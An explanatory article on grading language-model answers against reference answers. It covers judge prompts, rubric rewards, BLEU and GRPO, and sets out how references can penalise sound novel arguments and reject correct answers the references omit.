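# Grading against reference answers and the penalty on novel arguments

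## What does it mean to grade an answer against a reference?

Grading against a reference means having a second language model, the judge, score a language model's answer to a question with the help of a reference answer (an example of a correct or good response to the same question). Researchers first used judges to compare chatbots. Developers now also use them in training, where the judge's scores determine which kinds of answer a model will produce more often. A reference helps the judge catch mistakes it would otherwise miss, but it can also lead the judge to give a good argument a lower score because the reference doesn't contain it.

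### From a score to a reward

Much of the vocabulary for this practice comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, usually from 1 to 10. Either can be done with a reference answer (reference-guided judging) or without one (reference-free judging). Using a model as the judge appealed mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons in which neither declared a tie, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

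A score becomes a reward once a training algorithm uses it. For example, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions. The model being trained, called the policy, wrote 16 answers to each question. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated all 16, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compared each answer's reward with the group's average and made answers above the average more probable and answers below it less probable. Because only differences within the group count, a judge that marks every answer down by the same amount does little harm, but one that regularly takes a point off one kind of answer steers the policy away from that kind.

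Judges are also used in preference training, which learns from choices between outputs instead of numerical scores. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare outputs written for the same instruction, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen output more probable relative to the rejected one.

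### Why open questions need a judge

Answers to arithmetic and programming problems can be graded without judges. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the usual method. For a maths problem with a definite result, the model writes its final answer in a box, and a rule compares it with the known result. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the code on test cases. DeepSeek used such rules wherever it could, because a model in training can't easily exploit them. It had no such rule for creative writing, so a reward model (a model trained to output a score) rated the text.

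Philosophy and strategy are like creative writing in this respect, although their answers can be right or wrong. A program can check whether a quotation is genuine or a formalised inference is valid, but not whether a premise about personal identity is plausible or an objection is fatal. A recommendation on how a small country should respond to a blockade may be tested only once, years later, under conditions that nobody can repeat. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this sort of work, which empirical feedback and formal methods cannot easily evaluate, "conceptual research".

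People cannot reliably grade every kind of answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that human approval does not indicate correctness on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" in AI safety research. A participant in the online discussion of *can we safely automate alignment research* said that human evaluation has a decent record in biology, physics and computer science, but a worse one in philosophy and futurism. A judge that imitates human approval would presumably have the same weakness, which is a large part of the case for giving it a reference answer.

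### Four kinds of reward

The simplest reward is a direct rating without a reference. Gunjal and colleagues used one as a baseline, in which the judge saw a question and an answer and rated overall quality from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). An essay on free will that gets an 8 earns a high reward, based only on the question, the essay and the judge's training.

A grader who uses a reference answer still rates each answer on a scale, but also has a text to compare it with. One of the medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues used asked how much sodium bicarbonate doctors should give a man with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents, but recommends about 150 because a rapid correction is dangerous. An answer that also recommends 150 compares better with the reference than one that prescribes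 all 780 at once.

"Rating against a reference" covers very different instructions to the judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives the judge the reference only as additional context, and the judge still evaluates the whole response. Gunjal and colleagues told their judge to rate an answer by "how well it compares to the reference response". Shi and colleagues tied the grade most closely to the reference in a variant called RefMatch, where the judge mainly matches meaning and style and picks the output more similar to the reference. A novel argument presumably has a better chance of scoring well under the first instruction than under RefMatch.

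A text-overlap score dispenses with the judge and counts shared words. The best-known is BLEU, which researchers devised for machine translation. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, give its definition:

BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)

Here p₁ is the share of the answer's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. The w's are weights. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the answer is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the answer. An answer half as long as its reference therefore keeps 37% of its score. ROUGE, a related metric, instead measures how much of the reference appears in the answer.

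In an example from Chang and colleagues, a user asked for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The response with headings for both languages and the reference's figure of 6.1 billion scored 0.18, and the other response scored 0.10. Such counting works better than one might expect. With five references per question, BLEU agreed with human preferences 74.2% of the time, a few points below purpose-built reward models and well above the 65.1% from always choosing the longer response. It did poorly on maths and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can be written quite differently.

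The last kind of reward uses a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge can check one at a time. Rubrics have become a common source of reward for open-ended tasks, and, as *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, most methods take for granted that a good rubric already exists. Gunjal and colleagues produced theirs by giving a language model the question and a reference answer and asking for 7 to 20 criteria. The reward is the sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria divided by the sum of all the weights:

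reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is the weight of a criterion, and each c is 1 if the answer satisfies that criterion and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which they phrased positively so that avoiding a mistake earns credit.

One of their chemistry questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and requests an explanation that covers solubility constants and emulsifiers. The table shows their rubric applied to an imagined answer that gets the chemistry right but leaves out those two side topics.

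| Criterion | Label | Weight | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies ethanol as the better solvent | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Explains the result by polarity | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Discusses the role of solubility constants | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Explains the effect of emulsifiers | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Analyses the properties of the acid and solvents | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
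| Avoids treating the acid as an ionic compound | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |
| Adds further examples or detail | Optional | 0.3 | No |

The weights of the satisfied items add up to 3.6 and all the weights add up to 5.3, so the reward is 3.6/5.3, or about 0.68. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser version, in which the judge reads the whole list and gives a single overall rating from 1 to 10.

Rubrics vary a lot in how much they take from the reference. The reference for the chemistry question is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. It accounts for only the first row of the rubric, and the rubric-writing model supplied the rest from the question and its own knowledge. In the bicarbonate case, the reference runs to several paragraphs and its particular choices became requirements, so recommending about 150 milliequivalents is an essential criterion.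 The rubric writer's instructions did include a caution that the reference was "not necessarily exhaustive".

### Where reference-guided judging came from

Grading against a reference answer began as a way to fix mistakes by language models acting as judges. Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 made mistakes when grading elementary maths problems that it could solve on its own. One problem asked for the total price of some books. GPT-4 gave the correct total, $280, when asked directly. But when it judged two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it wrote out the correct subtotals, incorrectly added them up to $295 and declared that answer right.

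To fix this, the researchers first had GPT-4 answer the question without seeing the candidates' answers, then placed its solution in the judge's prompt as the reference. They tested this on ten maths questions, with GPT-4 judging each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, and the separately written reference reduced them to 3. The test was tiny, but later work with many more judges and questions has also found that references help.

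A reference written by a language model can be wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the 40 references that GPT-4 wrote for the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, the question set published by Zheng and colleagues, and found 15 of them incorrect or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when the correct area was 3. They compare a judge without a good reference to a student who could not answer an exam question and must now grade answers to it without the answer key.

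Trainers took up the idea for a related reason. Strict rules reject correct answers that arrive in an unexpected form. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), Su, Yu and colleagues compared a rule that looked for the reference label inside the response with a judge that used the reference to decide whether the response was correct. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training stage for Alibaba's Qwen3 models with three sources of reward: rules, a reward model without references, and an older Qwen model that scored each response against a reference answer. The developers chose the reference-guided judge partly to avoid the rules' false negatives (correct answers marked wrong), which are also the main worry about grading against references.

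Shi and colleagues extend the argument to questions with no definite answer. They observe that automatic checkers compare an output with a gold-standard solution, while judges in preference training usually work without one. A judge with a reference might serve as a "soft verifier" where no real verifier can exist. This approach is also practical, because good sample answers may be available where human preference ratings are too expensive to collect.

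### One right answer, or one among many

That extension changed what a reference is. The reference "1066" is the only right answer to the question of what year the Battle of Hastings took place, so a response that disagrees with it is wrong. A reference essay on whether death harms the person who dies is just one of many acceptable responses, and an answer can differ from it in structure, argument and even conclusion and still be excellent. Krumdick and colleagues relied on this difference when they kept the maths and reasoning questions of MT-Bench and left out open-ended tasks such as a travel blog post about Hawaii, which has a wide range of acceptable answers.

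Both sorts of reference can appear in the same place in a judge's prompt, under the same label. Unless the instructions specify which sort it is, the judge has to infer it from the question. Many references also combine the two. In the bicarbonate example, the formula gives 780, while "about 150" is a cautious clinical choice, described in the reference as prudent. A philosophical reference would usually combine them as well, because what Kant wrote is a matter of fact, while several views on whether he was right are defensible.

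### Novel, sound and standard arguments

In logic, an argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. People rarely prove their premises outside mathematics, so for open questions we call an argument sound, more loosely, if its reasoning holds together and its premises survive informed criticism. A sound argument may or may not be novel. For grading, an argument is novel if its main reasoning appears in neither the reference nor the canonical source behind it, which is a text, such as an encyclopedia entry, that the trainers treat as authoritative. Arguments whose main reasoning appears in either one are standard.

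An argument is novel in this sense if the reference does not contain it. Suppose the reference on death contains only the argument that death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would have had. An essay might argue instead that people can suffer harms they never experience, such as a betrayal they never discover, and that death could be a harm of this kind. Philosophers know this argument well, but it is novel relative to this reference. If the judge marks the essay down for that reason, the judge has made an error called a false rejection. A different essay might claim that death must be harmful because everybody fears it. That argument is also absent from the reference, but it deserves a low score because it is a bad one, since people fear harmless things too. The opposite error, a false acceptance, would occur if an essay recited the deprivation argument, drew a conclusion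 that does not follow from it, and scored well because it sounded right.

Human graders can rate quality without rating familiarity. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains expert ratings of 951 critiques of position texts in fields including decision theory, ethics and the philosophy of mind. The experts rated how central the attacked point was, how strongly the critique attacked it, how correct its claims were, how clear it was and how much of it was irrelevant. None of these scales measures whether the critique was new.

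The novelty penalty is how many more points a sound novel argument loses than an equally sound standard one when the judge is given a reference. Suppose a judge gives the standard essay 8 and the novel one 7 without a reference, but 8 and 5 with one. The penalty is two points. The novel essay was already one point behind without the reference, so that point has some other cause. Measuring the penalty requires pairs of arguments that people agree are equally sound. Mathematics can supply such pairs because experts can check a proof line by line, but in philosophy experts may disagree about the premise that makes an argument new.

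## How can a reference lower the score of a sound but unfamiliar argument?

A reference can lower the score of a sound argument in at least four ways. The judge may have instructions to reward resemblance to the reference. A rubric based on the reference may give credit for only one way of reaching the conclusion. The judge may treat anything absent from the reference as a mistake, or may miss that an answer makes one of the reference's points in a different form. More than one of these can affect the same answer.

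One example is the question of whether the experience machine refutes hedonism. Hedonism here is the view that only the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a person's experiences makes their life go better or worse for them. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives anyone who plugs into it whatever experiences they would like, while they believe that everything is real. The standard argument starts with the claim that most people would refuse to plug in for life, even though life in the machine would be more pleasant. If they are right to refuse, something other than pleasant experience matters, and hedonism is false.

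A different argument involves a woman who already lives in the machine and can choose between two programmes that would feel exactly the same to her. In one, her closest friend is another person connected to the machine, and in the other, the friend is a simulation. Hedonism implies that the two programmes are equally good for her. But the one with the real friend seems better, so hedonism is false. A hedonist would deny that the real friend makes her life better, just as he would deny that people are right to refuse the machine. But unlike the standard argument, this one isn't open to the common reply that people refuse the machine only because they are attached to their present lives, since the woman stays in the machine whichever programme she picks.

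Suppose that the judge's reference contains only the standard argument, and that the policy comes up with the friend argument.

### Instructions that ask for resemblance

The judge may be following its instructions when it marks the friend argument down. RefEval, Shi and colleagues' main prompt for comparing two outputs, tells the judge to work out why the reference succeeds and then "compare how closely an output matches" it. The next rule is to discourage "extraneous content" that "goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output". In a version for scoring single outputs from 1 to 5, the same rule adds that such content should "result in a lower score".

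If "extraneous" means irrelevant, the rule doesn't penalize the friend argument. But under the rule, a judge compares the content with the reference, not with the question, and so could reasonably decide that the entire friend argument is extraneous.

The rule makes sense for many of the tasks Shi and colleagues tested it on. One of their test sets has 319 pairs in which the worse output departs from the instruction but looks appealing, perhaps because of an engaging tone or better formatting. A judge that discounts extra material is presumably less likely to prefer such outputs. The researchers also left brainstorming and open question answering out of another test set, partly because subjective tasks might add noise. RefEval agreed with human preferences more often than their reference-free prompt did (79.1% against 73.7%), but that is little evidence of how well it would grade philosophical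 essays.

RefMatch goes further and has the judge pick the output with "closer similarity to the reference". The judge must first identify which aspects of the reference are essential given the instruction, and shared words or formatting don't count if the output fails to do what the instruction requires. A judge could decide that the essential aspect is a good argument about the machine, in which case the friend argument matches, or that it is people's refusal to plug in. If a competing essay repeats the reference's argument, the friend essay will probably lose even if the judge thinks it is better, because the judge has to pick the more similar one.

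*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, has a judge assess how well an answer agrees with the model solution, with an emphasis on correctness, completeness and legal argumentation. The emphasis on argumentation leaves some room to credit a well-argued minority view, but the judge still assesses agreement with the model solution.

A reference can come without such instructions. HREF-Ref, an earlier prompt that Shi and colleagues used as a baseline, directs the judge to a human-written response when checking facts, format and natural language. Its questions about how helpful an output is and which output the judge prefers don't mention that response. Going by the wording alone, the friend argument would have a better chance under this prompt.

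### Criteria that assume one route

Rubrics can cause the same problem even without an instruction about similarity. In the bicarbonate example from Gunjal and colleagues, one essential criterion requires the response to "correctly identify and apply the formula" in the reference, which multiplies the patient's base deficit by his weight and by 0.3. Another criterion, labelled important, requires the steps of that calculation.

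An answer might recommend the same 150 milliequivalents for a different reason, which is to start with a modest dose, repeat the blood tests and adjust. Even if it met every other criterion, it would lose 1.0 for the formula and 0.7 for the steps, out of a total weight of 5.3, and score 0.68. Both deductions are for the same omission, and the patient would receive the same dose over the first four hours.

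A more careful judge can't fix this, because the reward formula lowers the score for every unmet criterion and gives no credit for anything outside the list, even alternative reasoning the judge considers excellent. The looser version, which uses a single overall rating, leaves the judge a little more room, but the judge is still supposed to base that rating on how well the response satisfies the rubric.

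The labels add to the difficulty. Gunjal and colleagues told the rubric-writing model to call a medical criterion essential if a response without it would be invalid. That rule works well for a safety warning but badly for a step in one of several possible solutions, because a model that is shown only one solution can't easily tell which of its steps every good answer would need. In the medical training set, 31% of all criteria were labeled essential and another 34% important, so a wrong label can take many points from a sound answer.

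### Absence treated as error

An argument's absence from a reference is sometimes good evidence against it. How good depends on how complete the reference is. Let p be the probability that the reference would include a given sound argument, and q the probability that it would include a given unsound one. By Bayes' rule, finding that an argument is absent multiplies the odds that it is sound by

(1 − p) / (1 − q)

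Suppose the reference contains nothing unsound, so q is 0. If the reference is a list that covers 95% of the correct answers to a factual question, the multiplier is 0.05, and an answer missing from the list falls from a 50% probability of being correct to about 5%. If the reference is an essay that contains one of twenty sound arguments, the multiplier is 0.95, and the probability for a missing argument falls only from 50% to about 49%. A judge that treats a reference essay like a nearly complete list will therefore reject many sound arguments.

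In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), three judges for open-ended questions had the reference list as "their only evidence", so nothing else in the input could support a correct answer that wasn't on the list. Another grading prompt in the same paper directs the judge to a factual note assembled from Wikipedia when an answer matches none of the references.

The most direct evidence that judges treat absence as error comes from a very different task. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check tool calls, which are requests from a language model to other software. For instance, a request for details of a rental car includes a vehicle ID, and the judge decides whether the ID is right. Some correct values never come up in the conversation because they are defaults, which the software's documentation specifies for settings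 the user doesn't mention. In one benchmark, all seven judges were given that documentation but still accepted correct defaults less often than correct values from the conversation, by between 14 and 51 percentage points.

The judges had no good reason to be more suspicious of defaults, since 77% of the proposed defaults were correct, compared with 75% of the values from the conversation. Adding a line that restated the default and listed related words in the request changed acceptance by at most about 6 points. Ma and colleagues then had a separate model, which did not see the proposed value, write down the expected value with an explanation. When this text confirmed that the default applied, the judges accepted between 73% and 88% of the correct defaults. The judges already had the information they needed, but they did much better when they were also given the expected answer.

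These figures don't apply directly to essays. The language models among the judges ran with their reasoning turned off and gave a yes-or-no verdict on one value at a time, while a judge of essays may be able to think an argument through first. But the friend argument puts the judge in a similar position, because the essay contains everything needed to assess the argument, and the judge can either do that or look for the argument in the reference.

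### Points that the judge fails to match

Judges often split a text into claims and check them one by one. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. A judge can split the answer and check whether the reference supports each claim, or split the reference and check whether the answer covers each claim. The friend argument would do badly either way. Under the first method, the judge would find no support in the reference for the claim that a real friend makes the woman's life better. Under the second, it would find that the answer leaves out people's refusal to plug in.

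Splitting the reference can be very strict. In one test, Zhang built answers from half of the reference's contents, so an answer could be entirely correct but incomplete. Judges that split the reference labelled about 75% to 95% of these answers as only partially supported, compared with 13% to 56% for judges that split the answer. Zhang had defined a supported answer as a complete one, so these labels were correct. But the judges that split the reference also flagged most of the full-length answers written by a language model for the same kind of question. Zhang hadn't verified that those answers were complete, and some of the flags were presumably right. None of these tests included a sound answer that relied on different reasoning, so the prediction about the friend argument is based on how the methods work, not on a measurement.

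Matching can also fail because a criterion describes a point too narrowly. The friend argument does not satisfy "infers from people's refusal to plug in that something besides experience matters", but it does satisfy the broader "uses the machine to show that something besides experience matters". *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) found that 44% of a set of philosopher-written rubrics for moral dilemmas were too specific by the benchmark's own standard, and that rewriting them raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

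### Three essays on the experience machine

The table shows how these problems can add up. The rubric and essays are invented, but the weights are from Gunjal and colleagues. The standard essay gives the usual argument in full. The recital covers the same material but never explains why people's refusal to plug in would show that anything besides experience matters. The third essay presents the friend argument.

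| Criterion | Weight | Standard essay | Recital | Friend essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that, for hedonists, only experience affects well-being | 1.0 (essential) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infers from the refusal to plug in that something else matters | 1.0 (essential) | Yes | No | No |
| Answers the objection that people are just attached to their present lives | 0.7 (important) | Yes | Yes | No |
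| Gives Nozick's own reasons for refusing | 0.3 (optional) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoids confusing hedonism with the claim that people always pursue pleasure | 0.9 (pitfall) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | 3.9 in total | 3.9/3.9 = 1.00 | 2.9/3.9 = 0.74 | 1.9/3.9 = 0.49 |

The friend essay scores a quarter of a point lower than an essay that leaves out the central step of its own argument. It also loses 0.7 of the available weight for not answering an objection that doesn't apply to it. The judge filled in the table correctly, since the friend essay doesn't contain those items.

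If the second criterion required only that the essay use the machine to show that something else matters, the friend essay would rise to 0.74, tying with the recital but still scoring well below the standard essay. Broadening this criterion would therefore help, but it wouldn't be enough while the rest of the list followed the standard discussion.

The gap affects training when the scores serve as rewards. If these three essays made up a whole group in GRPO, the average reward would be 0.74, so training would make the standard essay more probable and the friend essay less probable, and would barely change the probability of the recital.

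### Measuring the novelty penalty

As a formula, the novelty penalty is a difference between two differences:

novelty penalty = (S₁ − N₁) − (S₀ − N₀)

S is the average score of a set of sound standard answers, and N is the average score of equally sound novel ones. The subscript is 1 if the judge had a reference and 0 if it did not. In the example, the gap with the rubric is 1.00 − 0.49 = 0.51. If the judge gave the same two essays 0.90 and 0.80 without a reference, the gap would be 0.10 and the penalty would be 0.51 − 0.10 = 0.41.

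The second gap is included because judges may prefer familiar arguments even without a reference. Their own knowledge of a subject can override a reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference they were given. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges were especially likely to err by rejecting answers that matched the new reference. A judge that learned the standard argument about the experience machine in training might likewise favour it when given no reference, and that preference shouldn't count towards the penalty.

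The two conditions also need to be as similar as possible. Comparing a rubric with a plain rating would confuse the effect of the reference with that of using a checklist. A better baseline for a rubric is another rubric based on the question alone, which Gunjal and colleagues also tried. RefEval and the matching reference-free prompt share most of their rules, but RefEval adds both a reference and instructions to match it, so we couldn't tell which of the two caused a difference in scores. A good experiment would keep the reference fixed and vary the instructions, telling one group of judges to look for similarity, another to treat the reference as an example, and a third, explicitly, that they may accept other arguments.

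Finding equally sound arguments is the hardest part. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* gives some reason to think it can be done, because it argues that philosophical arguments are easier to evaluate than philosophical conclusions. Few big debates in philosophy have been settled, but people on both sides often agree on which arguments are important. Two philosophers who disagree about hedonism might still agree that the friend argument is about as strong as the standard one. They should rate the arguments before seeing the reference. Even so, experts know the standard arguments well and may favor them too.

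One way round this is to use each argument as the reference in turn. Suppose that A is the standard argument and B is the friend argument. The judge scores both with A as the reference, then scores both again with B as the reference. The average penalty is

½ × [(A's score − B's score, with A as reference) + (B's score − A's score, with B as reference)]

If A is a better argument than B by one point, this adds a point to the first bracket and subtracts one from the second, so the difference cancels out. The gaps without a reference also cancel out. The two halves are also worth reporting separately, because if B loses more when A is the reference than A loses when B is the reference, the judge's familiarity with A probably adds to the effect of the reference.

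### Why bad novel arguments belong in the test

If an experiment contained only sound arguments, a judge that gave every unfamiliar essay a 9 would show no novelty penalty, even though it would be useless for training. A reference may also help a judge recognise a bad unfamiliar argument. The invented scores below show two judges that give the same scores without a reference but respond differently to one.

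| Essay | No reference | Judge A with reference | Judge B with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, standard | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Sound, novel | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Unsound, standard | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Unsound, novel | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Both judges take three points off the unsound novel essay when they have the reference, which is an improvement. But Judge A also takes three points off the sound novel essay, so Judge A's novelty penalty is (9 − 5) − (9 − 8) = 3, while Judge B's is 0. Judge A also gives the unsound standard essay an extra point because its content looks familiar.

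Judge A still ranks the sound novel essay three points above the unsound one, as it did without the reference. A test of whether it can tell good novel essays from bad ones would therefore not detect the problem. Ma and colleagues compared acceptance rates in their own study because, as they pointed out, a judge can score all the values of one kind lower, right and wrong alike, and still rank them against each other equally well. In training, the sound novel essay also has to compete with standard essays, and judge A now scores it lower than an unsound standard essay.

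### Would a capable judge accept alternatives if told to?

The strongest objection is that careless prompting causes the penalty. Developers can delete the rule about extraneous content, write criteria about goals instead of steps, and tell the judge that the reference is one good answer among many. A capable judge would then recognise the friend argument as sound and score it accordingly. These changes would remove instructions that ask for resemblance, and many narrow criteria. They might not stop a judge from treating a point as an error because it is absent from the reference, or from failing to notice that an answer matches the reference, because those mistakes depend on how the judge uses the reference.

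The work of Lee and colleagues gives the objection some support. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at grading by references that it had reason to think were wrong, and its accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points in the main tests. If it follows an instruction to rely on a reference that closely, it may well follow an instruction to look beyond one. But looking beyond a reference is harder than comparing an answer with it, because the judge must decide whether an unfamiliar argument is sound, and the reference gives it little help with that.

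*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined judges that saw an earlier score before giving their own. Neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the earlier score's influence, but the researchers tested these remedies on only one combination of model and task. The anchor was also just a number, whereas a reference essay contains reasons that the judge can examine.

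The largest judge in the study by Ma and colleagues, a model with 27 billion parameters, was much harder to trick into a false acceptance than three other judges, but it was still prone to false rejections. In one test, the researchers added excerpts that happened to contain a wrong value. The three other judges accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 wrong values, while the largest judge accepted 2. Yet it accepted correct defaults 36 points less often than correct values from the conversation, a wider gap than for either of the two smaller models from the same family. Nobody had told it to accept values that the conversation didn't mention, however, so this isn't a direct test of the objection.

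To test the objection directly, researchers could give a strong judge the reference and instruct it to give full credit to any sound argument the reference omits. The objection would be right if the novelty penalty fell to about zero while unsound novel essays kept their low scores, and wrong if a clear penalty remained. If sound and unsound novel essays both gained points, the instruction would only have made the judge more lenient.

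The test would have to be fairly large, because a handful of essays could easily miss a half-point penalty, which is enough to influence training if it is consistent. Suppose the penalty varies between pairs of arguments with a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. Estimating the average penalty to within a quarter of a point, with 95% confidence, would take (1.96 × 1.5 / 0.25)², or about 140 pairs.

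## How often are correct answers rejected because the reference omits them?

False rejections are easiest to count in factual question answering, because researchers can check the answers against other sources. One test question asks for the largest city in Ohio, and its reference list gives the outdated answer "Cleveland". A judge that had only the list gave the correct answer, "Columbus", a score of 0.

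### Correct answers missing from the list

The Ohio example comes from *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. While developing a new grader, the researchers gathered 624 answers to factual questions and had people label them. A judge that saw only the references, and had to call each answer right or wrong, made 66 false rejections and 5 false acceptances. Most of the false rejections occurred where the references were incomplete. The 66 false rejections are 10.6% of all the answers, so the judge must have rejected a higher percentage of the correct ones.

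Some of the 624 came from EVOUNA, a public collection of answers that five older systems, including GPT-4, gave to factual questions. EVOUNA labels an answer by whether it agrees with the references. The annotators found 26 factually correct answers that EVOUNA labels incorrect. Judges with only the references gave these answers mean scores of 0.291 to 0.339 on a scale from 0 to 1, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.645 to 0.780.

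That is a large gap, and the 26 answers show how judges treat a correct answer that the list omits. But we can't use them to estimate how often lists omit correct answers, because they were included for being mislabelled in EVOUNA, and the reference-only judges worked from the same lists. For that, we would need a sample that wasn't selected for errors.

The researchers then drew such a sample, of 998 new EVOUNA answers, about half of them labelled incorrect. They chose 400 for annotation, including all 167 on which their own grader and the reference-only judges disagreed and 233 picked at random from the rest. Two annotators saw only the question and the answer and looked up the facts themselves, and a third settled their 44 disagreements. After weighting the results to represent the whole sample, the researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect in EVOUNA were correct,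 and about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong.

The 30% is a share of rejected answers. The share of correct answers that the labels reject also depends on how often they reject anything. If they reject a share r of a system's answers, and the 30% and 4% hold, the false rejection rate is

0.30r / (0.30r + 0.96(1 − r))

In the sample, with r a little under a half, about 22% of correct answers are rejected because the reference omits them. For a better system, with r at 20%, the share would be about 7%.

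The table shows how several graders did on the 384 answers that the annotators could call correct or incorrect. A perfect grader would have 0 in both columns.

| Grader | Average score lost by correct answers | Average score given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Checks whether the answer contains a reference | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Judge choosing "correct" or "incorrect" | 0.20 | 0.03 |
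| Judge choosing any score from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Judge choosing one of five levels | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Judges are much better than exact matching at recognising a correct answer in different words, but most of their errors are still rejections of correct answers. The study's own grader, which can also use a factual note, cut the loss on correct answers to 0.08.

These figures cover only short, factual answers in English, and the judges in the table all ran on one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The annotators were unpaid colleagues and acquaintances of the researchers. They agreed well on the random answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only moderately (0.50) on the answers that matter most here, those where graders disagreed. References can also contain errors, and when the researchers audited the reference lists for 52 questions, they found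 11 partly wrong.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers can also distort decisions that depend on the labels. In a pilot with 141 answers, the researchers used exact-match labels to choose among methods for estimating a model's confidence. Exact matching rejected 42% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so it favoured methods that gave correct answers too little confidence. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the chosen methods accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than the model's own stated confidence did, and only 8 fewer wrong ones. A repeat on new questions found a much smaller effect, which may have been due to chance.

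### Judges with instructions not to penalise silence

The reference-only judges in the table had fairly careful instructions. The right-or-wrong judge was told to accept "true alternative answers," not to "treat absence from evidence as false," and to withhold a score when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. This bears on the objection that a capable judge would accept alternatives if told to.

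The DeepSeek judges scored 99.5% of the answers, and the right-or-wrong judge marked "Columbus" wrong, so the instruction on withholding scores failed here. But the prompt also told the judges to use only the evidence supplied, which left them no permitted way to confirm the alternative. This may have kept them from overriding a reference they knew to be wrong.

Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model, declined to score between 8% and 13% of the answers. Its average error on those it scored was lower than DeepSeek's, but on the 285 labelled answers that every grader scored with Terra, the two models did about equally well. Terra's advantage seems to come mostly from declining to score the contested answers.

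A "cannot judge" verdict helps in training only if the trainers handle the missing score sensibly. In tests of four earlier graders, between 79% and 89% of the answers that received this verdict were correct, so giving them a reward of 0 would mostly penalize correct answers.

### Unsupported by Wikipedia

The same problem arises with individual claims in longer texts. *FEVER* (2018), an early dataset for checking claims against Wikipedia, labeled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Annotators used the third label when nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim.

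*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) dropped the distinction between claims that a source contradicts and claims that it never mentions. The method splits a text into short claims and calculates the share that a knowledge source supports. In a test on biographies written by language models, with Wikipedia as the source, relevant claims were labelled either supported or not supported, so both kinds counted as not supported.

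Min and colleagues deliberately defined a claim's truth relative to a source that users trust, and an omission from that source can be evidence that a claim is false. If an actress had starred in a famous film, her Wikipedia page would probably mention it. But they also classed as an error the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities, because his page doesn't say so. The score treats both omissions the same way, even though plenty of actors give to charity without Wikipedia recording it.

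Min and colleagues searched other sources for support for 30 claims that the reference did not support, and found it for 3. A sample that small is consistent with anywhere from about 3% to 26% of unsupported claims being true.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They used VeriScore, a successor to FActScore, to extract the verifiable claims from biographies and check each one against ten web search results. They then checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article, which left three fifths of the web-supported claims unsupported.

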